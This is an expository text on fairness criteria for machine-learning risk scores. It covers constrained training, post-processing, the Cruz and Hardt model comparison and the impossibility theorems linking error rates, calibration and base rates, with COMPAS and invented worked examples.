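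Woodworth and colleagues proved that finding a predictor with nearly the lowest hinge loss and nearly equal error rates takes exponential time in the worst case, even for linear predictors, which add up weighted features. The proof assumes that a certain logic problem, refuting random K-XOR formulas, is itself hard. Practical methods therefore either solve an easier problem than the one the developer cares about or have no guarantee of success.

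### Stand-ins for the gap

In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016), Zafar, Valera and colleagues developed the idea of equal error rates at about the same time as Hardt and colleagues, and called it "disparate mistreatment". Their stand-in measures how far each wrongly classified person lies from the decision boundary, the line in the space of features that separates flagged from unflagged people. To equalize false positive rates, they assign each false positive its distance past the boundary and everyone else a zero, then require the covariance between this number and group membership to be close to zero. This constraint is still not convex, but it is a difference of two convex functions, which fast methods can handle approximately.

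The covariance used as a stand-in can differ from the real gap for two reasons. It counts one person far over the boundary as much as several people just over it. It also averages over everyone in a group, including people with Y = 1, so it depends on base rates. Suppose that both invented groups have a false positive rate of 20 per cent and that every false positive lies one unit past the boundary. The average distance across the whole group is 0.10 in group 1, where half the people have no new arrest, and 0.14 in group 2, where 70 per cent have none, so the constraint would treat these equal rates as unequal.

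Zafar and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which the groups had the same base rate, so this second problem did not arise. In one test, an unconstrained model had false positive rates of 25 per cent for one group and 6 per cent for the other. As they tightened the constraint, the two rates converged, partly because the boundary rotated and produced new false positives in the group that had been better off, which is another case of levelling down, this time during training. In another test, one group had more errors of both kinds, with a false positive rate of 33 per cent against 8 and a false negative rate of 26 per cent against 12. Constraining either rate alone could widen the gap in the other, and constraining both greatly reduced accuracy.

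Donini, Oneto and colleagues proposed a simpler stand-in in 2018, which Oneto and Chiappa's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) later generalized. Their method uses the hinge loss for prediction errors but a straight-line loss in the constraint. Because a straight line doesn't curve, the upper and lower limits on the gap between groups are both convex. For equal opportunity, the constraint then requires people with Y = 1 to have nearly the same average score in each group. Groups with equal average scores can still have very different true positive rates. If everyone with Y = 1 in one group scores 0.6, while half of those in the other score 0.2 and half score 1.0, both averages are 0.6, but a threshold of 0.5 flags all of those in the first group and only half in the second. Oneto and Chiappa's guarantee therefore depends on how closely the straight-line loss follows the real one on the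 data used.

Woodworth and colleagues relax equalized odds itself. Their condition, "equalized correlations", uses only second moments, meaning variances and covariances:

Cov(R, A) × Var(Y) = Cov(R, Y) × Cov(Y, A).

With two groups and a yes-or-no label, this works out as

gap in average score = (average score when Y = 1 − average score when Y = 0) × gap in base rates.

For a yes-or-no prediction, this is the equation that McNamara derived from equalized odds, but a predictor can satisfy it without satisfying equalized odds. Suppose two groups are the same size and both have a base rate of 50 per cent. If the predictor has a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent in one group, and rates of 60 and 40 per cent in the other, it flags half of each group and satisfies the equation, although both error rates differ by 20 points between the groups.

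This weaker condition is easy to impose. For a linear predictor, it is a single linear equation, so the training problem stays convex. When features, group and label together follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the condition is equivalent to equalized odds for linear predictors, but yes-or-no labels such as rearrest are not Gaussian. Woodworth and colleagues also found that, for this condition and under squared loss, post-processing the best unconstrained linear predictor gives exactly the same result as constraining it during training.

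### Turning the constraint into weights

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) keeps the real error rates and removes their stepwise jumps by mixing models. For each person, the software picks one of several trained models at random, with fixed probabilities, and uses its prediction. If one model's false positive rate is 10 percentage points higher for group 1 and another's is 10 points lower, using each half the time makes the two groups' rates equal. A mixture's error rates are weighted averages of its models' error rates, so they change smoothly as the probabilities change. The remaining task is to find the right models to mix.

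The method compares each group's rate with the rate for everyone who has the same label. Equalized odds with two groups then consists of eight limits, since each group has two rates and each rate can be too high or too low. For every limit k, a penalty λₖ of zero or more sets the price of exceeding it. Adding the penalties to the error gives a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σₖ λₖ × (gapₖ(Q) − ε),

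where Q is the mixture.

The algorithm treats this as a game. A learner chooses Q to make L small, and an opponent chooses the penalties to make L large. If the mixture exceeds a limit, the opponent can raise the penalty for that limit, so the learner does best by making as few errors as possible while staying within the limits. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its choice, the learner's mixture solves the original problem. Agarwal and colleagues cap the total of the penalties at B so that the game can end. This cap lets the final gaps exceed the tolerance by a small amount that shrinks as B grows.

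The penalties start out equal, so those for "too high" and "too low" cancel, and the first model is the one that ordinary training would produce. After each round, the algorithm raises the penalties on limits that the latest model exceeded, relative to the others, and lowers those on limits with room to spare. It multiplies the penalties instead of adding to them, a method called exponentiated gradient. The learner then chooses the single model that does best against the new penalties. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a preset amount ν by departing from the average of its choices so far. The final predictor averages the learner's models by using each equally often.

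The learner's task in each round is ordinary training with different costs for different people. For a person in group a with label y, the cost of a flag changes by

λ(a,y) / p(a,y) − Σ λ(·,y) / p(y).

Here λ(a,y) is the penalty for that group's rate being too high minus the penalty for its being too low, and the sum is over all groups. The term p(a,y) is the share of the data that is in group a and has label y, and p(y) is the share that has label y, regardless of group.

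In the invented example, suppose a flag leads to detention, so only false positive rates need to match. People with no new arrest make up 60 per cent of the data, with 25 per cent coming from group 1 and 35 per cent from group 2. Every mistake starts with a weight of 1. If the opponent sets a penalty of 0.3 on group 1's false positive rate being too high, wrongly flagging someone in group 1 has a weight of 1 + 0.3/0.25 − 0.3/0.60 = 1.7. In group 2 the weight is 1 − 0.3/0.60 = 0.5. Missing someone who will have a new arrest still has a weight of 1 in either group.

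| Penalty on group 1's excess | Cost of a false positive in group 1 | Cost of a false positive in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | −0.5 |

Any training program that accepts weights can handle the middle row by counting people with no new arrest 1.7 times in group 1 and 0.5 times in group 2. In the last row, the weight for group 2 is negative, so training rewards flagging people in that group who had no new arrest. The method of Agarwal and colleagues handles a negative weight by reversing the label, so the program would train on those 700 people as if they had been rearrested, at half weight. Whether penalties rise that far depends on the data, but the constraint doesn't prevent it, because fewer false positives in group 1 or more in group 2 would satisfy it equally well.

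Agarwal and colleagues proved that the final mixture has close to the lowest error possible within the limits, and that its gaps among new people are close to the tolerance. The margin for each gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people in the relevant group with the relevant label, so the smallest such set has the widest margin. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round, which is in general the same NP-hard problem as before. In their experiments they used standard logistic regression and decision tree programs, which only approximate the best model.

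The proven limit on running time is very loose. For two groups, with B at 100 (which lets gaps exceed the tolerance by about 1 point) and ν at 0.01, the limit is about 3.5 billion rounds. In measurements from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), the method took roughly ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary training.

The same procedure works for demographic parity and most conditions on error rates, but not for predictive parity or calibration. These compare people who received the same prediction, and that group changes whenever the model does.

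A mixture also brings back the coin toss, since two people with identical records can get different decisions depending on which model the software picks. Agarwal and colleagues offer a grid search for developers who want to avoid this. It trains one model for each of many combinations of adjustments to the error penalties and keeps the one with the best balance of error and gap. Equalized odds requires only two adjustments for two groups but six for four groups, and searching over six takes too much computation. The single model may be a little less accurate or slightly exceed the limits, but *FIFA* (2022) prefers grid search for large models to save memory, since a mixture has to store every model it uses.

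The tolerance ε in this method limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate in either direction, so two groups can differ from each other by up to 2ε, which users can easily miss. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, notes this for the version in AIF360, a software toolkit. An agency that promises a gap of no more than 5 points between groups should therefore set ε to 2.5 points.

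### Using the group only in training

All these methods require each person's group during training, to calculate the gap between groups, but not always afterwards. Zafar and colleagues leave the protected attribute out of the features, so the finished model never receives it, and the reduction allows the same. Post-processing requires the group for every decision. If an agency does not record race or sex when it makes a decision, or is legally barred from using it, constrained training may be the only one of the two it can use.

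Leaving group membership out of the model's inputs reduces accuracy somewhat. On their artificial data, Zafar and colleagues found that their method performed as well as post-processing when both could use the group, and was about 5 per cent less accurate when only post-processing could. This is probably because, if the groups need different treatment for their error rates to match, a model without access to the group can treat them differently only through features that correlate with membership, so it will misclassify people whose features are unusual for their group.

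Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with post-processing on four data sets, covering American incomes, COMPAS records, American bar exam results and Dutch occupations. Post-processing made the gaps statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes produced more errors than their method did at an equally small gap. To make the comparison fair, they let every method use each person's group at decision time. The results therefore support constrained training in general, but do not show how well it works without that information.

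### A case where post-processing fails

Woodworth and colleagues constructed an example in which post-processing is no better than guessing, although an accurate predictor with equal error rates exists. Half the people have Y = 1. Group membership A, coded 0 or 1, matches Y for 95 per cent of people. One other feature, X, matches Y for 90 per cent, and its errors are unrelated to A. (The proof covers a whole range of such numbers.)

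The most accurate yes-or-no predictor copies A and ignores X, because A is right more often and X is never strong enough evidence to outweigh it. This predictor is wrong for only 5 per cent of people, but it flags everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Post-processing can then use only the prediction and the group, which are identical here. It can equalize the error rates only by treating everyone alike, for instance by flagging nobody, which is wrong for half the people. Constrained training would instead find the predictor that copies X, which satisfies equalized odds and is wrong for 10 per cent.

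This does not contradict the optimality proof by Hardt and colleagues, which requires a score equal to each person's true probability. In the example, that probability is 99 per cent when A and X are both 1, 68 per cent when only A is 1, 32 per cent when only X is 1, and 1 per cent when both are 0. Applying a threshold of 80 per cent to the group with A = 1 and 20 per cent to the other group reproduces X exactly. The damage comes from discarding the score before the adjustment. Tang and Zhang also call their result on yes-or-no predictors complementary to the proof by Hardt and colleagues.

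A score can also lose the information in X. Woodworth and colleagues show that if the developer restricts the model, for example to a single feature, even a model that predicts probabilities will choose A and drop X, and no threshold can recover it. This danger is more realistic than the original example, because agencies often want a short checklist that staff can follow. If the items were chosen only for accuracy, some of the discarded ones might have made it possible to equalize error rates with little loss of accuracy.

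Their own proposal combines the two approaches by training a model under a constraint on half the data and then post-processing it on the other half. Constrained training alone can leave a larger gap among new people when the model is more flexible, because a flexible model can fit the constraint to quirks of the training data. Post-processing sets only four probabilities, so it has little room to do this. If the constrained model is already within 3 points of equalized odds, removing the rest of the gap adds at most 3 errors per 100 people. The method makes nearly the best possible use of data, but its training step is too slow to run exactly on any interesting type of model.

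The guarantee also assumes that the chosen type of model includes a predictor with exactly equal error rates, which Tang and Zhang consider generally false without randomness. They show that when the label is a quantity instead of a yes or no, a linear predictor can fail however much data the developer has. In their set-up, the feature and the label each contain random noise, and no linear predictor that uses the feature satisfies equalized odds unless both kinds of noise are Gaussian. Whether randomness helps depends on how it is added. On a data set about crime in American communities, adding noise to a linear model did not bring it closer to equalized odds, but feeding noise into a neural network did.

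### A comparison of 11,000 models

By 2023, hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt, the latter a co-author of the original method, argued that most of the comparisons behind these claims were unfair. Post-processing usually removed the whole gap, while the other methods removed only part of it and so kept more accuracy. The methods also often started from different models, so one could outperform post-processing simply because its underlying model was better.

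To fix the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of post-processing that accepts a tolerance. It is still a linear program, but each group's point can differ from the others by up to that tolerance.

"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" introduced a method called unprocessing. It takes a model trained under a fairness constraint, keeps its scores, and chooses the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring any gap in error rates between groups. This shows how accurate the scores would be without the constraint. It also lets researchers compare post-processing with constrained training using the same scores, instead of applying post-processing to a separate model that may be better or worse.

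They then trained 11,000 models on six data sets. Five came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and had 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. Their tasks were to predict income, employment, health insurance coverage, commuting time and whether a person had moved house. The sixth was a medical survey of about 49,000 people. The main tests compared four racial groups, and the census tests were repeated with only Black and white people. The constrained methods included both versions of the reduction by Agarwal and colleagues and FairGBM, which builds a constraint into gradient boosting, a technique that adds up many small decision trees. They also tested two methods that alter the data before training. They trained each combination of method and model type 50 times with different settings.

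On each data set, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed every model, picked the most accurate, and post-processed it to a range of tolerances. On fresh data, this model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within the margin of statistical error. A developer who can use group membership at decision time could therefore train the most accurate model available and choose the tolerance later. Changing the tolerance means solving a small linear program, which takes seconds, instead of retraining the model.

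Fairness methods may still be useful in training. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, a fairness method had produced the model that was most accurate after unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt suggest that these methods may have gained from using more computing power. The experiment shows that their advantage lay in better scores, which post-processing could also use.

The finding fits the theory, because gradient boosting on large tables of data probably produces scores close to the true probabilities, as the optimality proof by Hardt and colleagues requires. The finding may not hold for images or text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test, or for small data sets. The medical survey, their smallest data set, gave results in the same direction but with wide margins of error. With only two groups, two of the census tasks had gaps below 1 point before any adjustment, so they were of little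 use for comparing methods.

Cruz and Hardt also tested only methods with ready-made software, which left out the methods of Zafar and colleagues and of Woodworth and colleagues. They used no criminal justice data, and deliberately excluded the COMPAS records, citing biased measurement and other serious flaws in how the data were gathered. Risk scores in courts typically rest on thousands of cases, not millions, and often on a few simple factors. Under these conditions, a score is least likely to be close to the true probability. The comparison is encouraging but not conclusive for such scores, and an agency would do well to test both approaches on its own records.

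### Exact equality or a tolerance

Tolerances are useful partly because closing the last few points of a gap between groups often adds the most errors per point. In the invented example, exact equalized odds added 112 errors. If the agency allows each error rate to differ by up to 5 points between the groups, the best solution adds 82, about a quarter fewer. When decisions are based on a score, a tolerance can also remove the need for randomness. In an example by Cruz and Hardt, a tolerance of 5 points was enough for every group to have a fixed threshold.

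Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, recommend this approach for risk assessment. They would minimize a weighted sum of errors while keeping the gap in false negative rates within a small tolerance, such as 5 per cent. They argue that this makes a solution easier to find and can raise accuracy, but they do not test it on data. Their formula as printed includes only false negatives, so an agency could solve it perfectly by flagging everyone. The proposal makes sense only if the formula also penalizes false positives, as an earlier one in the paper does.

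Wu and colleagues acknowledge the more basic difficulty that a tolerance does not specify which group may be worse off. A 5-point tolerance can leave a disadvantaged group 5 points behind or put it 5 points ahead, and they expect putting it ahead to cause legal controversy in the United States. An algorithm that minimizes errors will usually leave the same group worse off, because that requires the least change. In the invented example, group 1 had the complaint, and the solution with a tolerance still leaves it worse off by the full 5 points, with a false positive rate of 29 per cent against 24 per cent for group 2.

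Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, argue for exact equality instead, because a tolerance can change the solution unpredictably and a very small one can make the calculation unstable. Like the reduction, their algorithm adjusts penalties after each round of training, but it has one penalty per equation, which can be positive or negative, and produces a single model instead of a mixture. They also extend the theory of learning under constraints to equations, although the guarantees need stronger assumptions than those for limits with a tolerance.

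Barthakur and Chamon tested exact equality on the COMPAS records, for demographic parity only, using ten random splits of the data. It gave the smallest gap between groups in the share flagged, about the same as a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points. A tolerance of 1 percentage point left a noticeably larger gap. The choice of tolerance therefore matters, but a developer could get about the same result as exact equality by choosing a very small one. The equality is also not fully exact, because they replaced the step function with a smooth curve to make training possible. It holds only for that approximation, and only on the training data.

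For most agencies, sampling error limits how small a useful tolerance can be. In the invented example, group 2's true positive rate of 56 per cent is based on 300 people with a new arrest, which gives a margin of error of between 5 and 6 points either way. An agency with records of this size could impose exact equality in training, but it could not tell from the same number of new cases whether the real gap was 0 or 5 points.

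## When groups have different base rates

Equalizing error rates does not change the base rates, which limits what else an agency can make equal. In the invented example, flagged people in both groups originally had a 70 per cent chance of a new arrest. After the adjustment for equalized odds, that chance was still 70 per cent in group 1 but fell to 50 per cent in group 2. Choosing different probabilities in the adjustment would not have avoided this, because a group's error rates and base rate together determine the share of its flags that are correct.

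### An identity linking the rates

Chouldechova states the link as an equation. Let p be a group's base rate, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of its flagged people with Y = 1. Predictive parity means equal PPV. In a group of N people, p × N have Y = 1, and the predictor correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. The other (1 − p) × N have Y = 0, and it wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N of those. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is therefore

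FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p).

That ratio also equals (1 − PPV) / PPV, since PPV is the correct share of all flags. Setting the two equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

The first factor is the odds of a new arrest in the group, which are 1 in group 1 and 0.43 in group 2. The second factor is 0.43 in both groups, because PPV is 70 per cent in both. Multiplying the two factors by the true positive rates, 70 per cent in group 1 and 56 per cent in group 2, gives false positive rates of 30 and 10.3 per cent, as in the original table.

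With PPV fixed at 70 per cent, the false positive rate is always 43 per cent of the true positive rate in group 1 and 18 per cent of it in group 2. An agency could match one of the two rates across groups. If both groups had a true positive rate of 70 per cent, their false positive rates would be 30 and 12.9 per cent. If both had a false positive rate of 10.3 per cent, their true positive rates would be 24 and 56 per cent. Both rates can match only if the predictor flags nobody, or if PPV is 100 per cent, which makes the second factor zero. For example, a predictor that flagged half the people later rearrested in each group, and nobody else, would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. No tool for predicting rearrest is close to that accurate.

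The identity explains why COMPAS had unequal error rates, but not the full size of the gap. The false positive rate for Black defendants was about 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates (51 and 39 per cent) accounts for a factor of 1.6, and the higher true positive rate for Black defendants accounts for another 1.4. Their slightly higher PPV lowered the ratio, multiplying it by 0.85. Northpointe could not control the base rates, but moving either group's threshold would have changed the other two factors. Chouldechova therefore concludes only that some imbalance had to exist.

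How much the imbalance affects a defendant depends on the penalty. Chouldechova analyses a simple sentencing policy that gives flagged defendants the longest sentence in a range and everyone else the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the average sentence differs between groups by the width of the range times the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS rates of 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants, and a range ten months wide, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 2.2 months more on average than white defendants who would not.

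### The same conflict for scores

The same trouble arises with scores, such as those COMPAS produces, even before they are turned into a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered every way of giving people scores between 0 and 1, by computer or by human judgement, and imposed three conditions. One is a strict form of calibration within groups, in which 60 per cent of the people who score 0.6 in each group have Y = 1. The other two adapt equalized odds to scores. People with Y = 1 must have the same average score in each group, and so must people with Y = 0.

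Their theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The proof is short. Under calibration, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members with Y = 1, because 100 people who score 0.6 contribute 60 to the total and include 60 people with Y = 1. The group's average score is therefore p. If x is the average score among people with Y = 0 and y the average among people with Y = 1, then

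(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, or x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The odds from Chouldechova's identity appear here too. If people with a new arrest have an average score of 0.60 in both invented groups, those without one must average 0.40 in group 1 and 0.17 in group 2. If the odds differ, x and y can be the same in both groups only if 1 − y is zero. Everyone with Y = 1 then scores 1 and everyone with Y = 0 scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

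Perfect prediction always meets the three conditions, but equal base rates only make it possible to meet them. For equal base rates, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a score that assigns everyone the base rate, which meets all three conditions but is useless. A more informative score can still fail to meet them if it predicts one group better than the other.

The theorem also covers yes-or-no predictions if the share of people with Y = 1 among the flagged serves as one score and the share among the unflagged as the other. This rules out the flag that is never wrong but catches only half the future arrests. Of the people it leaves unflagged, 33 per cent in group 1 and 18 per cent in group 2 would have a new arrest, so being unflagged would indicate a different risk in each group.

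Demographic parity has the same difficulty. A calibrated score averages p in each group, so the averages cannot match when base rates differ. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, find that a predictor can meet both demographic parity and equalized odds only if base rates are equal or it decides at random. In their invented example, a mortgage lender selects applicants from two age groups, of whom 10 and 33 per cent would repay on time. In both groups, it selects 30 per cent of those who would repay and 30 per cent of those who would not, which meets both criteria but is no better than selecting at random. McNamara's equation gives the same result, because the gap in flags is zero only when the base rates match or the true and false positive rates do.

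Bargh and colleagues of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security recommend comparing base rates before relying on demographic parity. Many legal frameworks favour demographic parity because an auditor can check it without knowing anyone's true outcome.

### Keeping the score calibrated

An agency may be reluctant to give up calibration. If a score of 0.6 meant a different risk for Black and white defendants, a judge would have a reason to consider race when reading it. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked out how much of equalized odds is possible for a score that stays calibrated. They measure errors by average scores. The generalized false positive rate is the average score among people with Y = 0, and the generalized false negative rate is 1 minus the average score among people with Y = 1. The agency chooses two weights, a and b, and equalizes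 a single cost:

cost = a × generalized false positive rate + b × generalized false negative rate.

Setting b to zero equalizes false positives alone. Pleiss and colleagues proved that the agency can equalize a second, different cost as well only if its predictor is perfect.

Their method leaves the group with the higher cost alone and raises the other group's cost by withholding information. For a randomly chosen share α of the better-served group, the software reports the group's base rate instead of the person's own score. The score stays calibrated, because people chosen at random from a group have Y = 1 at the group's base rate. The cost rises in proportion to α, so the share required is

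α = (cost in the worse-served group − cost in the better-served group) / (cost of a no-information score − cost in the better-served group).

The no-information score gives everyone in the better-served group that group's base rate, and no calibrated score for the group has a higher cost. If the worse-served group's cost is even higher, the agency cannot equalize the costs.

The flag in the invented example can serve as a calibrated score with two values in each group. Flagged people score 0.70 in both groups, while unflagged people score 0.30 in group 1 and 0.174 in group 2.

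| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized false positive rate | 42% | 23% |
| The same, with a no-information score | 50% | 30% |
| Generalized false negative rate | 42% | 53% |
| The same, with a no-information score | 50% | 70% |

The agency cannot equalize false positive rates, because it would have to raise group 2's rate from 23 to 42 per cent, and withholding every score in group 2 raises it only to 30. It cannot equalize false negative rates either, because withholding scores can raise group 1's rate to at most 50 per cent, and group 2's is 53. It can equalize a weighted cost. If a false negative counts twice as much as a false positive, group 2 has a slightly higher cost, and withholding the scores of 13 per cent of group 1 makes the costs equal. Both error rates still differ between the groups, since group 1 then has rates of 43 per cent for both errors, while group 2 still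 has a false positive rate of 23 per cent and a false negative rate of 53 per cent.

Pleiss and colleagues proved that, where the method works, no other calibrated solution has fewer errors, unless someone starts with a better score. They regard this as bad news because the method achieves equality by making predictions worse for one group, and it puts the burden on people picked by chance. Another algorithm might spread the burden less arbitrarily, but it would make at least as many mistakes.

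They tried the method on three data sets. The first contained American records with 14 features per person and was used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They wanted to equalize generalized false-negative rates between women and men, so that a recruiter would not underestimate women's pay more often than men's. The method did this, but it raised the overall error and widened the gap in false positives. On the same data, Hardt and colleagues' post-processing roughly equalized both error rates but lost calibration.

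The second data set covered 906 adults, some with a heart condition, divided into middle-aged people and seniors. A missed condition counted three times as much as a false alarm. The two groups' weighted error rates were nearly equal from the start, so the method changed little, although the groups still had different mixes of missed conditions and false alarms. Of the three cases, this was the only one in which Pleiss and colleagues considered the method viable.

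The third experiment tested whether COMPAS scores could have equal generalized false positive rates for Black and white defendants while staying calibrated. This was impossible because matching the rate for Black defendants would have required making white defendants' scores less informative than assigning each of them the white base rate. Post-processing and Zafar and colleagues' constrained training both matched the error rates, but neither kept the scores calibrated.

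Pleiss and colleagues conclude that an agency may do better to choose one goal than to seek a compromise. Like Hardt and colleagues, they also suggest collecting more data or better features, here for the group with the higher error rate. That is sensible advice, but it may not help much for rearrest, because a calibrated score would have to be far more accurate before the difference in base rates stopped mattering.

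### Equal meaning for the decision

An agency that gives up on equal error rates and keeps its score calibrated may still lack predictive parity, as the earlier example with scores of 6 and 9 showed. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) worked out the most accurate rule that satisfies predictive parity. They require both equal PPV and an equal false omission rate, the share of unflagged people with Y = 1.

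The algorithm finds every pair of these two rates that some rule could achieve in each group, then searches the pairs achievable in both groups for the best one. That pair is usually at the limit of what the score can achieve for one group but well within the limit for the other. The second group's rule must then include some randomness, so predictive parity, like equalized odds, can require making some decisions at random.

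Accuracy fell only slightly in the tests, from 88.2 to 86.8 per cent on American credit scores for Black and white people and from 81.9 to 81.7 per cent on Californian income records for men and women. The algorithm can also pick the rule closest to equalized odds among those that satisfy predictive parity, but that rule still cannot fully satisfy equalized odds.

In their COMPAS test, the most accurate rule with equal PPV and equal false omission rates flags every Black defendant who scores 5 or more. For white defendants, the rule is partly random, and the nearest fixed threshold is 6. Predictive parity therefore requires a somewhat higher threshold for white defendants, whereas equal false positive rates require a higher threshold for Black defendants.

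### One threshold or several

None of these criteria takes account of how much crime a rule prevents. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, started from public safety and treated fairness as a constraint on it. For them, Y = 1 means that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released before trial. X is everything the court can observe about the defendant, and d(X) is the probability that the rule detains someone with that record. They define the rule's "immediate utility" as

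u = E[Y × d(X)] − c × E[d(X)],

where E is the average over all defendants. The first term counts violent crimes prevented. The second counts people detained, each at a cost c between 0 and 1, in units of crimes prevented. Rearranging gives

u = E[d(X) × (Pr(Y = 1 | X) − c)].

If c is 0.3, detaining ten people with a 30 per cent risk prevents three crimes on average and does harm equivalent to three, so the net benefit is zero. Detaining someone with a 50 per cent risk increases the net benefit by 0.2, and detaining someone with a 20 per cent risk reduces it by 0.1. The best rule is therefore to detain everyone whose risk is at least c and nobody else. Because c is the same for every defendant, the same threshold applies to all of them.

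Corbett-Davies and colleagues then looked for the best rule among those with equal false positive rates, a condition they call predictive equality (not to be confused with predictive parity). They proved that this rule also uses thresholds on risk, but generally a different one for each group. Within a group, any rule that doesn't use a threshold can be improved by a swap that leaves the false positive rate unchanged. Suppose a rule detains someone with a 20 per cent risk and releases two people with a 60 per cent risk. Releasing the first person removes 0.8 expected false positives, and detaining the other two adds 0.4 each. The swap prevents one more crime on average. It also detains one more person, which lowers utility by c, but c is less than 1, so utility rises overall.

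When thresholds differ between groups, swapping people across groups can still improve safety. With thresholds of 40 per cent for group 1 and 20 per cent for group 2, the court releases a person in group 1 with a 39 per cent risk and detains one in group 2 with a 21 per cent risk. Detaining the first and releasing the second would prevent more crime with the same number in jail, but would violate the constraint. The theorem therefore shows that the constraint reduces safety, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward records to estimate by how much.

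Equal base rates would not remove this conflict. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more high-risk people. Under a single detention threshold of 30 per cent risk, that population had a higher detention rate and a higher false positive rate.

The theorem assumes the court knows each person's true risk and that risks spread continuously from 0 to 1, so that no large set of people is tied at the threshold. A court that applies a single threshold can still use race, because the record X can include it. If race helped to predict violence, two people of different races with otherwise identical records would have different risks. In the Broward data, adding race did not improve the predictions.

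The objective counts only violent crimes prevented and people detained, treating all violent crimes as equally bad and every detention as equally costly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that relaxing these assumptions would not significantly affect their formal results, but it can change what the theorem means in practice. The single threshold depends on the assumption of equal costs as much as on the aim of safety. If costs vary, the best rule detains a person whose risk exceeds that person's own cost of detention. If jail does more damage in one group, perhaps because more of its members would lose their jobs, maximizing utility would require a higher threshold for that group, even without a fairness constraint.

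The objective also does not account for who bears the burden of detention. A rule that jails 300 people from one neighbourhood has the same utility as one that jails 300 from across the county, if both prevent the same number of crimes. As the word "immediate" indicates, the objective leaves out long-term and systemic effects. It also leaves out alternatives to detention, such as support services or supervision outside jail, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention as possibly more effective and fairer. A court that accepts the theorem still has to decide whether this is the right objective and whether the gaps that a single threshold leaves between groups are unjust.

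### How far the conflict can be narrowed

Applying the criteria at different stages can soften the conflict. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) give conditions under which a score can be calibrated while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. A judge could then interpret the score the same way for everyone. The flags would still differ in PPV between groups, as Chouldechova's identity requires, so this helps only where people need the score itself to have a consistent meaning.

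Another is to accept small gaps. The same paper describes a method by Hsu and colleagues (2022) that adjusts a finished predictor to satisfy several criteria approximately at once. Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that as the permitted gaps shrink to zero, the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. Their equation shows how quickly this happens. With Broward's base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, suppose that a perfectly calibrated score must keep the groups' average scores within 5 points of each other, both among people with a new arrest and among people without one. Black defendants with a new arrest would then have to average at least 0.80, which no existing tool comes close to achieving. A score with no information would give them 0.51. If the permitted gap is 10 points, an average of 0.59 is enough, which a moderately accurate score might reach.

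With base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, as in the invented example, even a 10-point gap requires an average of 0.75. Approximate parity therefore helps when base rates are close, but much less when they are far apart. It also requires a justification for the size of the remaining gap.

A more radical reply is that base rates are not fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* models people who decide whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying a tax, knowing how an algorithm will classify them. Here Y = 1 means compliance and Ŷ = 1 is the favourable decision. Complying has a cost that varies from person to person. A favourable decision brings a benefit r, which the paper calls the stakes. Complying raises a person's chance of that decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so a person complies if

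cost of complying ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

The agency first equalizes both error rates across groups by random post-processing. It then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share of each complies. This makes the base rates equal, so predictive parity also holds. The paper proves that suitable stakes always exist in this model, but they may have to differ between groups, so that the same decision brings a larger reward or penalty to members of one group. It illustrates this with three examples in which costs are normally distributed.

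| Share complying with nothing at stake | Stakes | Share complying afterwards, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% in group X, 16% in group Y | Zero for X, positive for Y | 50% |
| 50% in group X, 16% in group Y | Equal and positive | 84% |
| 50% in group X, 84% in group Y | Equal and negative | 16% |

In the first example, complying is harder for group Y at every point of the distribution, so only unequal stakes can equalize compliance. If the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 40 percentage points, the benefit for group Y must exceed the benefit for group X by 2.5 times the difference in their average costs. In the second, group X's costs vary more widely, so a large enough reward, equal for both groups, equalizes compliance. In the third, equal stakes equalize compliance only if the "favourable" decision is a penalty. This levels down behaviour instead of predictions,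 because compliance falls in both groups.

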